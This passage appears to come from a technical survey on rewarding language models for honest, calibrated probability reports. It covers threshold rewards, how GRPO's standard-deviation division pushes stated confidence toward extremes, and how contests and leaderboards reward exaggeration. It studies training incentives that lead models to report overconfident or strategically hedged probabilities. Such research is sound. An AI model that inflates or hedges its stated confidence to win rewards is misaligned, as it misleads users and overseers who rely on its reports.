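Weighting all thresholds equally, with w(t) = 1, gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which is the Brier-log hybrid. Its infinite penalty comes from the highest thresholds, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 at a threshold of 99% and 999 at 99.9%.

Multiplying all the rewards at each threshold t by 1 − t removes these extremes without changing when the model should answer or abstain. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages such bounded rewards over a range of thresholds and obtains a correctness reward minus the Brier score, which is the same reward as RLCR. This is the formula above with w(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives f(c) = 2c − c² and g(c) = −c².

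The same formula shows the problem with the log score. For f to grow like ln c, the weight must be 1/t, which increases so fast near zero that the lowest thresholds have infinite total weight. If the range starts at a small positive threshold, the total is finite, and the result is the log score plus a correctness reward just large enough to make that score safe. With a lowest threshold of 0.001, the reward is the 6.9 calculated earlier.

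Tan and colleagues proved that, if rewards change smoothly with confidence, every safe proper reward is a weighted average of threshold rewards, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. Choosing a safe score for stated confidence therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. RLCR puts more weight on low thresholds than the hybrid does, so it gives the model a stronger incentive to attempt hard questions and a weaker one to avoid overconfidence near certainty.

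### Training a model to follow the threshold

Developers can also put a confidence threshold in the prompt and train the model to answer or abstain accordingly, without stating its confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination* tried this with random thresholds, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. The paper instead averaged over thresholds and trained the model to state its confidence as a number.

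He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to two causes. The training algorithm rescaled rewards, which usually erased the differences between thresholds, a problem discussed in the next section. Once they corrected this, the very large penalties at high thresholds dominated training and made it unstable. They therefore began with the original penalties and gradually moved to the version multiplied by 1 − t. Using that bounded version from the start was more stable, but the model didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds.

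With both changes, the method worked. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, increased its abstentions from about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model trained only for correctness.

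To compare this with RLCR, He and colleagues kept RLCR's answer only if its stated confidence was at least the threshold, t. They scored each model 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then averaged the scores over ten thresholds. The table shows results pooled across all questions. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold on average, counting thresholds the model met as zero.

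| Model size and training | Average reward (higher is better) | Shortfall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, RLCR | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| 4 billion, threshold in prompt | 0.214 | 0.013 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 0.236 | 0.025 |
| 30 billion, threshold in prompt | 0.261 | 0.001 |

The models trained on thresholds stayed closer to the requested accuracy, but at the smaller size they earned a lower average reward. Neither method worked well on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions about obscure facts, where both of the larger models fell short of the requested accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average.

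Threshold training allowed finer control than RLCR. RLCR's prompt didn't limit decimal places, but its model output only confidences that were multiples of 0.1, so any two thresholds between the same neighboring multiples always led to the same decision. On competition mathematics problems, the model that received a threshold responded to threshold changes of 0.01, at least on average over many attempts.

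But the model's decisions may not correspond to any single probability. It handles each threshold in a separate prompt, so it could answer a question at a threshold of 60% and abstain at 40%. He and colleagues don't assume that one underlying confidence explains the model's choices on each question. If the model states a probability instead, a single reply can't be inconsistent in this way, because that number determines the decision at every threshold.

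## Training algorithms that rescale the score

Programming the reward correctly may not satisfy Assumption 4, that the scorer applies the score exactly as written. Many training algorithms transform the rewards before they update the model, so the model learns from the transformed numbers. He and colleagues found that this step in their training algorithm usually erased the differences between confidence thresholds. It can also remove the incentive for truthful reports that a proper score provides.

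### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The algorithm in question is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers commonly use to train models to reason. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

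advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ).

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Training makes every token of a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and larger advantages have larger effects. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Subtracting the mean compares each reply with others to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer gets no credit for an easy question. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across prompts, which makes training more stable. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (November 2026) still applies both steps, using groups of eight replies.

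When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division affects what the model learns first more than what it eventually learns. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, training without the division maximizes the model's success rate p on each question, while training with it maximizes 2 arcsin √p. Both are highest when the model answers every question correctly. But with the division, a small improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

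The division does more harm when the size of a reward matters, as with He and colleagues' penalties. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions. After the division, the wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The threshold affects the advantages only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

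The size of a log score matters too. When an event has a 70% chance, a report of 99% scores higher than a report of 70% whenever the event happens. The honest report has the higher average score only because the 99% report scores so much lower when the event doesn't happen.

### Why dividing changes the best report

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO samples reports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for its probability. All four reports are scored on the same outcome. The table shows each report's advantage under the log score, first with only the mean subtracted and then also divided by the standard deviation. The averages weight the two outcomes by their true probabilities.

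| Report | Mean subtracted, event happens | Mean subtracted, it doesn't | Average | Also divided, event happens | Also divided, it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.212 | 0.592 | 0.029 | −1.40 | 1.14 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.058 | 0.304 | 0.051 | −0.38 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.076 | −0.101 | 0.023 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.194 | −0.795 | −0.103 | 1.28 | −1.53 | 0.44 |

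When the algorithm subtracts only the mean, the honest report has the highest average advantage. After the division, the honest report's average advantage is negative, and a report of 0.9 has the highest.

Subtracting the mean is harmless because GRPO samples the reports independently. The other three reports' rewards don't depend on the fourth report, so subtracting their share of the mean is the same as adding a number that doesn't depend on that report, which Assumption 4 allows. Each report's own reward also makes up a quarter of the mean, so the subtraction shrinks every average advantage by a quarter without changing their order. In a group of G reports, it multiplies the average advantages by (G − 1)/G. A related algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), avoids this shrinkage by comparing each reward with the mean of the others.

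Dividing by the standard deviation is different because the spread of the rewards depends on the outcome. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.151 if the event happens and 0.521 if it doesn't, so the division gives the event happening about 3.4 times the relative weight it should have. A forecaster would then do best to report about 89% instead of 70%. The skill score in weather forecasting has the same defect, since it also divides the log score by a number that depends on the outcome.

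The effect is clearest with only two reports. After the division, the better report has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores were. Under a strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, the higher report is better whenever the event happens. If the event has a 70% chance, the higher report gets the +1 in 70% of cases, and training pushes the reports up toward 100%.

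### Why reports drift to the extremes

In larger groups, the distortion depends on what the model already reports. A small change d in a report q changes ln q by about d/q and ln(1 − q) by about −d/(1 − q). If a group's reports cluster closely around q, the spread of their rewards is therefore proportional to 1/q when the event happens and to 1/(1 − q) when it doesn't. Dividing by these spreads multiplies the weight on the event's happening by q and the weight on its not happening by 1 − q. The report that training now favors has odds equal to

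(true odds of the event) × (odds of the current report).

When an event has a true chance of 70% and the model's reports cluster around 50%, training favors the honest report of 70%. But once the reports cluster around 70%, training favors about 84%. At 84% it favors 93%, and at 93% it favors 97%. The favored report is always higher than the current one, so the reports keep rising toward 100%. When the true chance is below 50%, they fall toward 0% in the same way.

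Using another proper score doesn't help, because closely clustered reports face the same distortion under any smooth, strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. Let f(q) be the reward for reporting q when the event happens and g(q) the reward when it doesn't. If an honest report maximizes the expected reward, q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) must be zero, so the slopes of f and g have sizes in the ratio (1 − q) to q. The log score has this ratio, and so does the Brier score, whose slopes have sizes 2(1 − q) and 2q.

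In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this feedback by simulating the advantages for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The division did little harm when the model's reports were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99. When the reports clustered near 0.7, the division made overconfident ones look better than they were, and this bias was larger still when the reports were already extreme. The pattern was similar with the Brier score.

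### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec then trained models with the log score as the reward, using RLOO, PPO, and GRPO with and without the division. Rewarding Doubt also used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

The first experiment used artificial data with known true probabilities. It had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had a randomly chosen chance of "yes". The "model" was only a table that held, for each category, the chance of giving each report from 0.01 to 0.99. Standard GRPO drove its reports to 0.99 in categories where "yes" was more likely than "no" and to 0.01 in the others. The other three algorithms produced reports close to the true probabilities.

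They also trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the results of real experiments in which scientists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model had to give the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing a named gene would strongly affect a cell trait described by 15 other genes. The test used genes whose suppression had not appeared in training.

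| Algorithm | ECE: artificial data | ECE: gene experiments | AUROC: artificial data | AUROC: gene experiments | Accuracy: artificial data | Accuracy: gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

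Accuracy, the share of events for which the report was on the correct side of 50%, barely differed between the algorithms, because turning 70% into 99% doesn't change which side the report is on. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The log score on new questions would reveal it. In the gene experiments, that score began to fall early in the standard GRPO run.

Bereket and Leskovec ruled out another possible cause. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one batch of replies can change the model, and this limit can bias the updates. On the artificial data, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 whether the limit was absent, ordinary or very strict.

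Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw similar overconfidence with the Brier score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with news headlines from before each forecast's date. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts aren't always mistakes, because some events are nearly certain. But in one case the model wrote in its reasoning that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero", and then reported exactly 0.

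Removing the division caused some of the model's replies to switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and trained on another 100,000 questions, which reduced both problems. The model trained using GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

Without the division, a few very large penalties can also dominate training, as He and colleagues found at high thresholds. Bereket and Leskovec limited the log score's penalties by restricting reports to the range from 1% to 99%, so no reward could fall below ln 0.01, or about −4.6.

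The division should also distort a model's stated confidence in its own answers. If developers repeated Rewarding Doubt with standard GRPO, every report in a group would concern the same fixed answer. If the model can't distinguish between a set of answers, 70% of which are right, all the reports would concern a right answer in 70% of the groups and a wrong one in 30%, just as in forecasting an event with a 70% chance. When the model chooses a new answer in each reply, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO then divides the rewards of both by the same number, so the distortion should be smaller, unless all the replies give the same answer.

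The division also harms other tasks when the rewards are noisy. If a group's replies are about equally good, most of the variation in their rewards is noise, which the division magnifies. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved open-ended writing when the rewards came from an imperfect model of human preferences, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

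### Events with several possible outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with any number of outcomes. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k, given the evidence the model has, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs. They proved that, in a large group, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as training on the original score with the true probabilities replaced by

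q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + δ)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/(σⱼ + δ)].

Suppose two outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. If we ignore δ, the first outcome's weight is 0.7/0.1 = 7 and the second's is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the model's best report for the first outcome is 7/8, or 0.875. The standard deviations have this 1-to-3 ratio when the reports cluster around 75%, so the result agrees with the odds rule above.

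Truthful reporting remains the target only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. A very large δ would also remove most of the distortion, because the program would divide by nearly the same number whatever the outcome. But Ye and colleagues used a δ of only 0.000001.

The distortion can also make reports underconfident. If the spreads in the example were 0.3 and 0.1, the best report would be about 0.44, closer to an even split than the true 0.7. This happens when the reports cluster around 0.25. With two outcomes the flattening is temporary, because the reports keep rising once they reach 0.44. With more outcomes, the division can also shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues show that the division sharpens a forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

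Their formula describes the incentive at one point in training, for reports based on the same evidence. But their model searched for news before each forecast, so the reports in a group could be based on different articles. They therefore tested the division by training GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) in four ways. All four versions then made 3,188 forecasts of real events. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

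| Training reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under either reward. For scale, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in the paper's main comparison, and a forecast that gave every outcome equal probability scored 0.771.

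Some of the difference under the Brier reward came from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. If these are excluded, the average Brier scores are about 0.714 with the division and 0.672 without it, and the gap is roughly half its original size. Under the log reward, the two versions had similar numbers of unusable forecasts, so these can't explain the difference there.

The division again had little effect on accuracy, measured here by how often the model's favored outcome occurred. Ye and colleagues compared the forecasts that were usable under both versions and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy (p = 0.099 for the Brier reward and 0.114 for the log reward). Most of the loss came from worse calibration, and the models trained with the division were too confident.

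### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if one reply doesn't affect the rewards of the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied rewards that break this condition, such as bonuses for giving a different answer from the rest of the group. A reply that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. GRPO therefore penalizes such replies and favors those that lower the others' rewards, although the developers wanted a high total reward for the whole group.

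One experiment used survey questions from many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so its answers over many attempts should match the country's distribution of opinion. The reward for each reply was twice the share of surveyed people who gave that answer, minus the share of the other replies in the same group of attempts that gave it. The group's expected reward is highest when the model's answer frequencies match the survey, much as the expected Brier score is best when a report matches the true probability.

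GRPO removes this incentive when it samples only two replies. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no. If the two replies agree, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing and the penalty for agreement has no effect. If they differ, yes gets 1.2 and no gets 0.8, even if the model already answers yes 90% of the time. The model is therefore in effect trained on the linear score, which is highest when it always gives the majority answer.

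As this predicts, the model's squared error against the survey distributions rose from 0.197 before training to 0.491 after. Gao and colleagues reduced the error to 0.081 by crediting each reply with its effect on the whole group's reward.

By the paper's formula, larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model trained on the 60–40 question would answer yes 80% of the time with groups of four and about 73% with groups of eight. However, the measured error was about 0.18 for both group sizes.

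This problem doesn't affect a log score applied to each stated probability separately, as Assumption 6 requires. It would matter if developers rewarded a model for how often its repeated answers agreed instead of scoring a probability it stated.

### When reinforcement learning is unnecessary

Developers who know the outcome can avoid these problems by training the reported probability directly by gradient descent, as Li and colleagues did for stated confidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA also reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on a different dataset, TriviaQA, from 0.190 to 0.039.

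*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a model that sorts court communications and gives a probability to each possible destination. The paper compares it with an RL method in which the model samples a destination from its probabilities. The reward is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to that choice. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the gradient descent update on the Brier score, so RL has the same optimum but adds noise from random sampling.

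Antunes and colleagues train on the log loss and a quadratic score together. The log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the quadratic score limits the influence of examples with wrong labels.

RL remains useful when the outcome reveals only whether the model's own choice was right. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong department may learn of the mistake without learning which department was right. RL is also useful when a model searches for evidence or writes out its reasoning before it reports a probability, as the model of Ye and colleagues did. Differentiating the score of that probability can improve how the model reports what it has found, but it doesn't show which other searches or lines of reasoning would have led to a better forecast.

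## Forecasts repeated over time or ranked against rivals

Gibbs' inequality applies to a single report scored on its own. But a model may forecast the same event several times as news comes in, and developers may rank its scores against those of other models. Repeated forecasting can preserve the incentive for honesty, but ranking usually weakens it.

### One outcome, several forecasts

AlphaBet, the training method of Ye and colleagues, has a model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome is known. On each date, the model searches a news archive limited to articles published by then and gives a probability to every possible outcome. The training data contain 1,028 events from Polymarket, with about four forecast dates each. The training program scores every forecast against the final outcome, and the objective is the sum of these scores.

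Because the forecasts share an outcome, their scores are correlated, and one surprise can lower them all. This doesn't change the incentive to report truthfully, because each report appears in only one term of the sum, and correlation between the terms doesn't affect the sum's expected value. Suppose the evidence supports 50% on the first date and will support either 80% or 20% on the second, with equal chances. The best first report is 50%, and the best second report is whichever number the new evidence supports.

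Other ways of combining the scores would remove the incentive to report honestly. If only the best report counted, the model could report 100% on one date and 0% on another and be sure of a perfect score. If only the last report counted, the model would have no reason to be honest in the earlier ones. A reward for consistency would discourage the model from responding to news. If the program added the squared difference between the two reports to their Brier scores, a model that reported 50% on the first date and now believes 80% would do best to report 65%.

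The incentive also fails if a score's weight depends on the outcome. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows how this can happen when a forecaster cares more about rewards that arrive sooner. In its example, the first player to win two matches wins the series. Suppose Alice has won the first match and has an even chance in each of the others, so she has a 75% chance of winning the series. She can win it after the second match but can lose it only after the third. A forecaster who gives a score that arrives after the second match 1.5 times the weight of one that arrives after the third does best to report 80%.

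Developers could make a similar mistake by averaging each event's scores instead of adding them. Suppose a model forecasts whether an event will happen within two weeks, making a new forecast at the start of each week until it happens. The event has a 30% chance of happening in the first week and a 20% chance of happening in the second. If it happens in the first week, there is only one forecast, which counts in full. Otherwise there are two forecasts, and each counts half. The first report that maximizes the model's expected score is then about 62%, instead of the true probability of 50%.

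The choice of questions can introduce a bias too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. A model trained on many such questions would learn to report probabilities that are right for the dataset but too high for open questions. AlphaBet's training events had also all resolved, so it may have a similar bias.

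### Evidence not found and evidence misjudged

Ye and colleagues compared a model with an ideal forecaster that makes perfect use of the whole archive. They proved that the model's expected loss exceeds the ideal forecaster's by exactly the sum of an information gap, which comes from evidence the model didn't find, and a reporting gap, which comes from misjudging the evidence it did find.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the full archive supports a forecast of 90% half the time and 50% the other half. The model hasn't found the article that distinguishes the two cases, so the best forecast from its evidence is 70%, but it reports 80%. Under the Brier score, the reporting gap is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The information gap is the average of (0.9 − 0.7)² and (0.5 − 0.7)², which is 0.04. The total is 0.05, the same as the average squared distance between 80% and the two ideal forecasts,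 90% and 50%.

A strictly proper score makes 70% the best report for this model. It also rewards the model for finding the missing article, which would improve its expected score by 0.04. But a model that never learns to find the article can still be honest and perfectly calibrated.

The main test used 797 forecasts of 230 events from Forecast-Dojo, a set of dated forecasting tasks, and 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. The Brier score is again the version that ranges from 0 to 2.

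| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| AlphaBet, several dates and a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
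| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought GLM-4.5-Air level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, on Forecast-Dojo, but it remained well behind human forecasters. Training narrowed the gap between its average log score and that of crowd forecasts made on the same dates from 0.73 to 0.40.

Training on several dates per event instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions used the same events and the same number of updates, but the multi-date version trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date instead of 1,028. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether adding dates for the same events helps more than adding new events would.

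The notebook, in which the model kept notes from one date to the next, didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training rewarded the model for each date separately, so it got no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts.

To separate the two gaps, they saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had found, then gave each set to several models that couldn't search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

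| Model reading the articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles AlphaBet found, by 0.011 to 0.016, so training had improved the search. Training improved reporting much more. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, roughly four-fifths of the total gain. It was also about 0.035 better with no articles, so much of what it learned was probably how to set sensible probabilities in general. Its reporting could seemingly still improve, because GPT-5.6 Terra made better forecasts from the same articles, though Terra may also have had more background knowledge.

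### How strongly a score rewards effort

AlphaBet could search without penalty, up to a limit of 200 tool calls per forecast. If developers penalized a model for each search, it would do best to stop when the expected improvement in its score fell below the penalty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that proper scores all reward honesty but differ in how strongly they reward precision.

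*Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) analyzes a forecaster that can simulate tomorrow's weather as many times as it likes, paying a fixed price per run. Each run independently shows rain with the true probability, p. The forecaster stops when another run would raise its expected reward by less than the price.

Multiplying any score by ten would buy more effort, so a fair comparison has to put the scores on the same scale. Noarov sets the lowest expected reward for an honest forecaster to 0 and the average reward for one who knows p to 1. If R(p) is the expected reward for an honest report of p, and each run has a small price c, the number of runs is about

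√(p(1 − p)R″(p) / 2c).

The second derivative R″ measures how sharply the reward curve bends at p. The sharper the bend, the more a small improvement in the forecast is worth. If each run reduces the reward by 0.0001, the log score makes about 161 runs worthwhile whatever the chance of rain. The Brier score makes about 173 runs worthwhile if the chance is 50%, 104 if it is 10% and only 34 if it is 1%. The log score therefore gives a forecaster more reason than the Brier score does to work out exactly how unlikely a rare event is.

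The forecaster's error, averaged over all chances of rain, is about 7% smaller under the log score than under the Brier score. This advantage is modest, and developers could match it by making the Brier reward about a third larger.

Other scores can reward effort much more, if developers know roughly what the forecaster believes beforehand. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) finds that, among scores between 0 and 1, the one that gives a forecaster the most reason to investigate a single quantity has a V-shaped reward curve with its lowest point at the forecaster's initial belief. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and an investigation would change this to either 0% or 10%. Under the Brier score, investigating gains only 0.0025 on average. Suppose instead that the forecaster says only whether the chance is above or below 5%. It earns 1 if it says "above" and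 the event happens, 0.053 if it says "below" and the event doesn't, and otherwise nothing. Investigating then gains about 0.026 on average, about ten times as much.

The V-shaped score is proper but not strictly proper, since it gives a forecaster no reason to report 10% instead of 20%. Li, Hartline and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this. But the incentive to report the exact number is then weak, and the training runs described earlier suggest that noise can hide a weak incentive.

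### When only the best score wins

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the higher log score wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The change lowers its expected log score by only 0.0002.

A forecaster who expects to lose has even more reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and faces a rival who reports 90%. An honest report wins only if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster sees a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% raises that chance to 80%, because the forecaster then wins if the event happens. Forecasters do tailor their reports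 to their rivals in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

When forecasters have many rivals, their reports can differ greatly from their beliefs. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all forecasters have the same belief. If there are enough forecasters, every report is 0 or 1 in equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing only their own report. For example, if ten forecasters believe an event has a 60% chance of happening, six report 1 and four report 0, and each has a 10% chance of winning. The average report is still 60%, but the winner's report shows only whether the event happened.

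Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster far better than its rivals can do best by hedging, even over many events. Many people had assumed that a large number of events would make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the leader knows which outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while its rivals know nothing and report 50%. With the log score and ten events, an honest report of 90% wins if at least eight of the likelier outcomes occur, which has a 93% chance. A hedged report of 70% needs only seven, which has a 99% chance. Hedging remains better than honesty with any larger number of events, but the gain soon becomes tiny because an honest leader also wins almost every time.

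Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be nearly honest if both think they have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about the outcomes and about how good the other's forecasts are.

### Contests that keep honesty optimal

The simplest remedy is to reward each forecaster according to its own score. Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest with a single prize cannot make honesty strictly best if its rule for choosing the winner is deterministic. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must have the same effect.

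They therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (its score − the average score of the others).

These chances add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only its own score, so the forecaster maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its expected score. If the lottery uses one minus the Brier score, then in the example with two forecasters who believe 60%, reporting 61% now lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%.

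The log score can't be used this way because its penalties have no limit, while a chance of winning can't fall below zero. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honest reporting the best strategy can always give the higher chance of winning to the forecaster with the higher expected log score. Clipping reported probabilities at both ends, as Rewarding Doubt does, would make the score usable but no longer strictly proper.

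A lottery often gives the prize to the wrong forecaster. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues reduce this problem by running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, but this still takes many events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) analyzes contests that guarantee only approximate honesty, meaning that a forecaster never benefits from reporting a probability far from their belief. One such contest adds random noise when it selects the winner. With n forecasters, the number of events it needs grows like log n, compared with n log n for the lotteries.

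Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no major competition that had adopted either method, which they attribute partly to the randomness. Their own deterministic method compares each forecast with the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% might be compared with 4% instead of 100%. This reduces the role of luck, and on real forecasting data it predicted later performance better than ordinary scoring did. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers only an idealized version that compares forecasts with the true probabilities.

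### AI systems on a leaderboard

Ranking a model on a leaderboard after it has been trained on its own score does not by itself make it exaggerate. Ranking can encourage exaggeration when it affects training or selection, for example when developers tune a model to come first, enter many versions and keep the winner, or train the next model on the winner's forecasts. Standard GRPO with groups of two, described in the previous section, already works like such a contest.

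Picking the model with the best score can favor exaggerated forecasts, even if no model exaggerates in order to win. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark with many questions that depend on one event, such as a presidential election with even odds. Suppose every question has a 90% chance of "yes" if one candidate wins and 10% if the other does. An honest model reports 50% on every question and has an average log score of −0.693. A model that assumes the first candidate will win reports 90%. Its expected score is −0.325 per question if that candidate wins and −2.083 otherwise, or −1.204 overall. This is much worse than the honest model's score, but on a long list of questions the overconfident model still wins about half the time. If a leaderboard includes many models with different biases, one of the overconfident ones will probably come first.

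In 2025 Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether language models make such bets, because the models' forecasts on related questions were not very consistent. Tuning or repeated selection could produce the betting pattern without any model planning it.

The pressure weakens as the number of independent events grows, because luck matters less. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies how companies choose models to enter on leaderboards, also finds that they gain less from strategic entries when samples are large. But a thousand questions that depend on one election provide little more protection than a single question. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, starting from different dates, so that no single event affects them all. A model that bets everything on one even-odds event in each of three periods has a one-in-eight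 chance of being right in all three.

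## Predictions that change the event they predict

A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast can make investors sell. Here the forecaster influences the event, so Assumption 3 fails. McCarthy saw this problem in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. A model that chooses its own answer has almost total influence over whether that answer is wrong. A public forecast usually has less influence over the event it predicts, and how far the forecast with the best expected log score differs from the honest one depends on how strongly people react.

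### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

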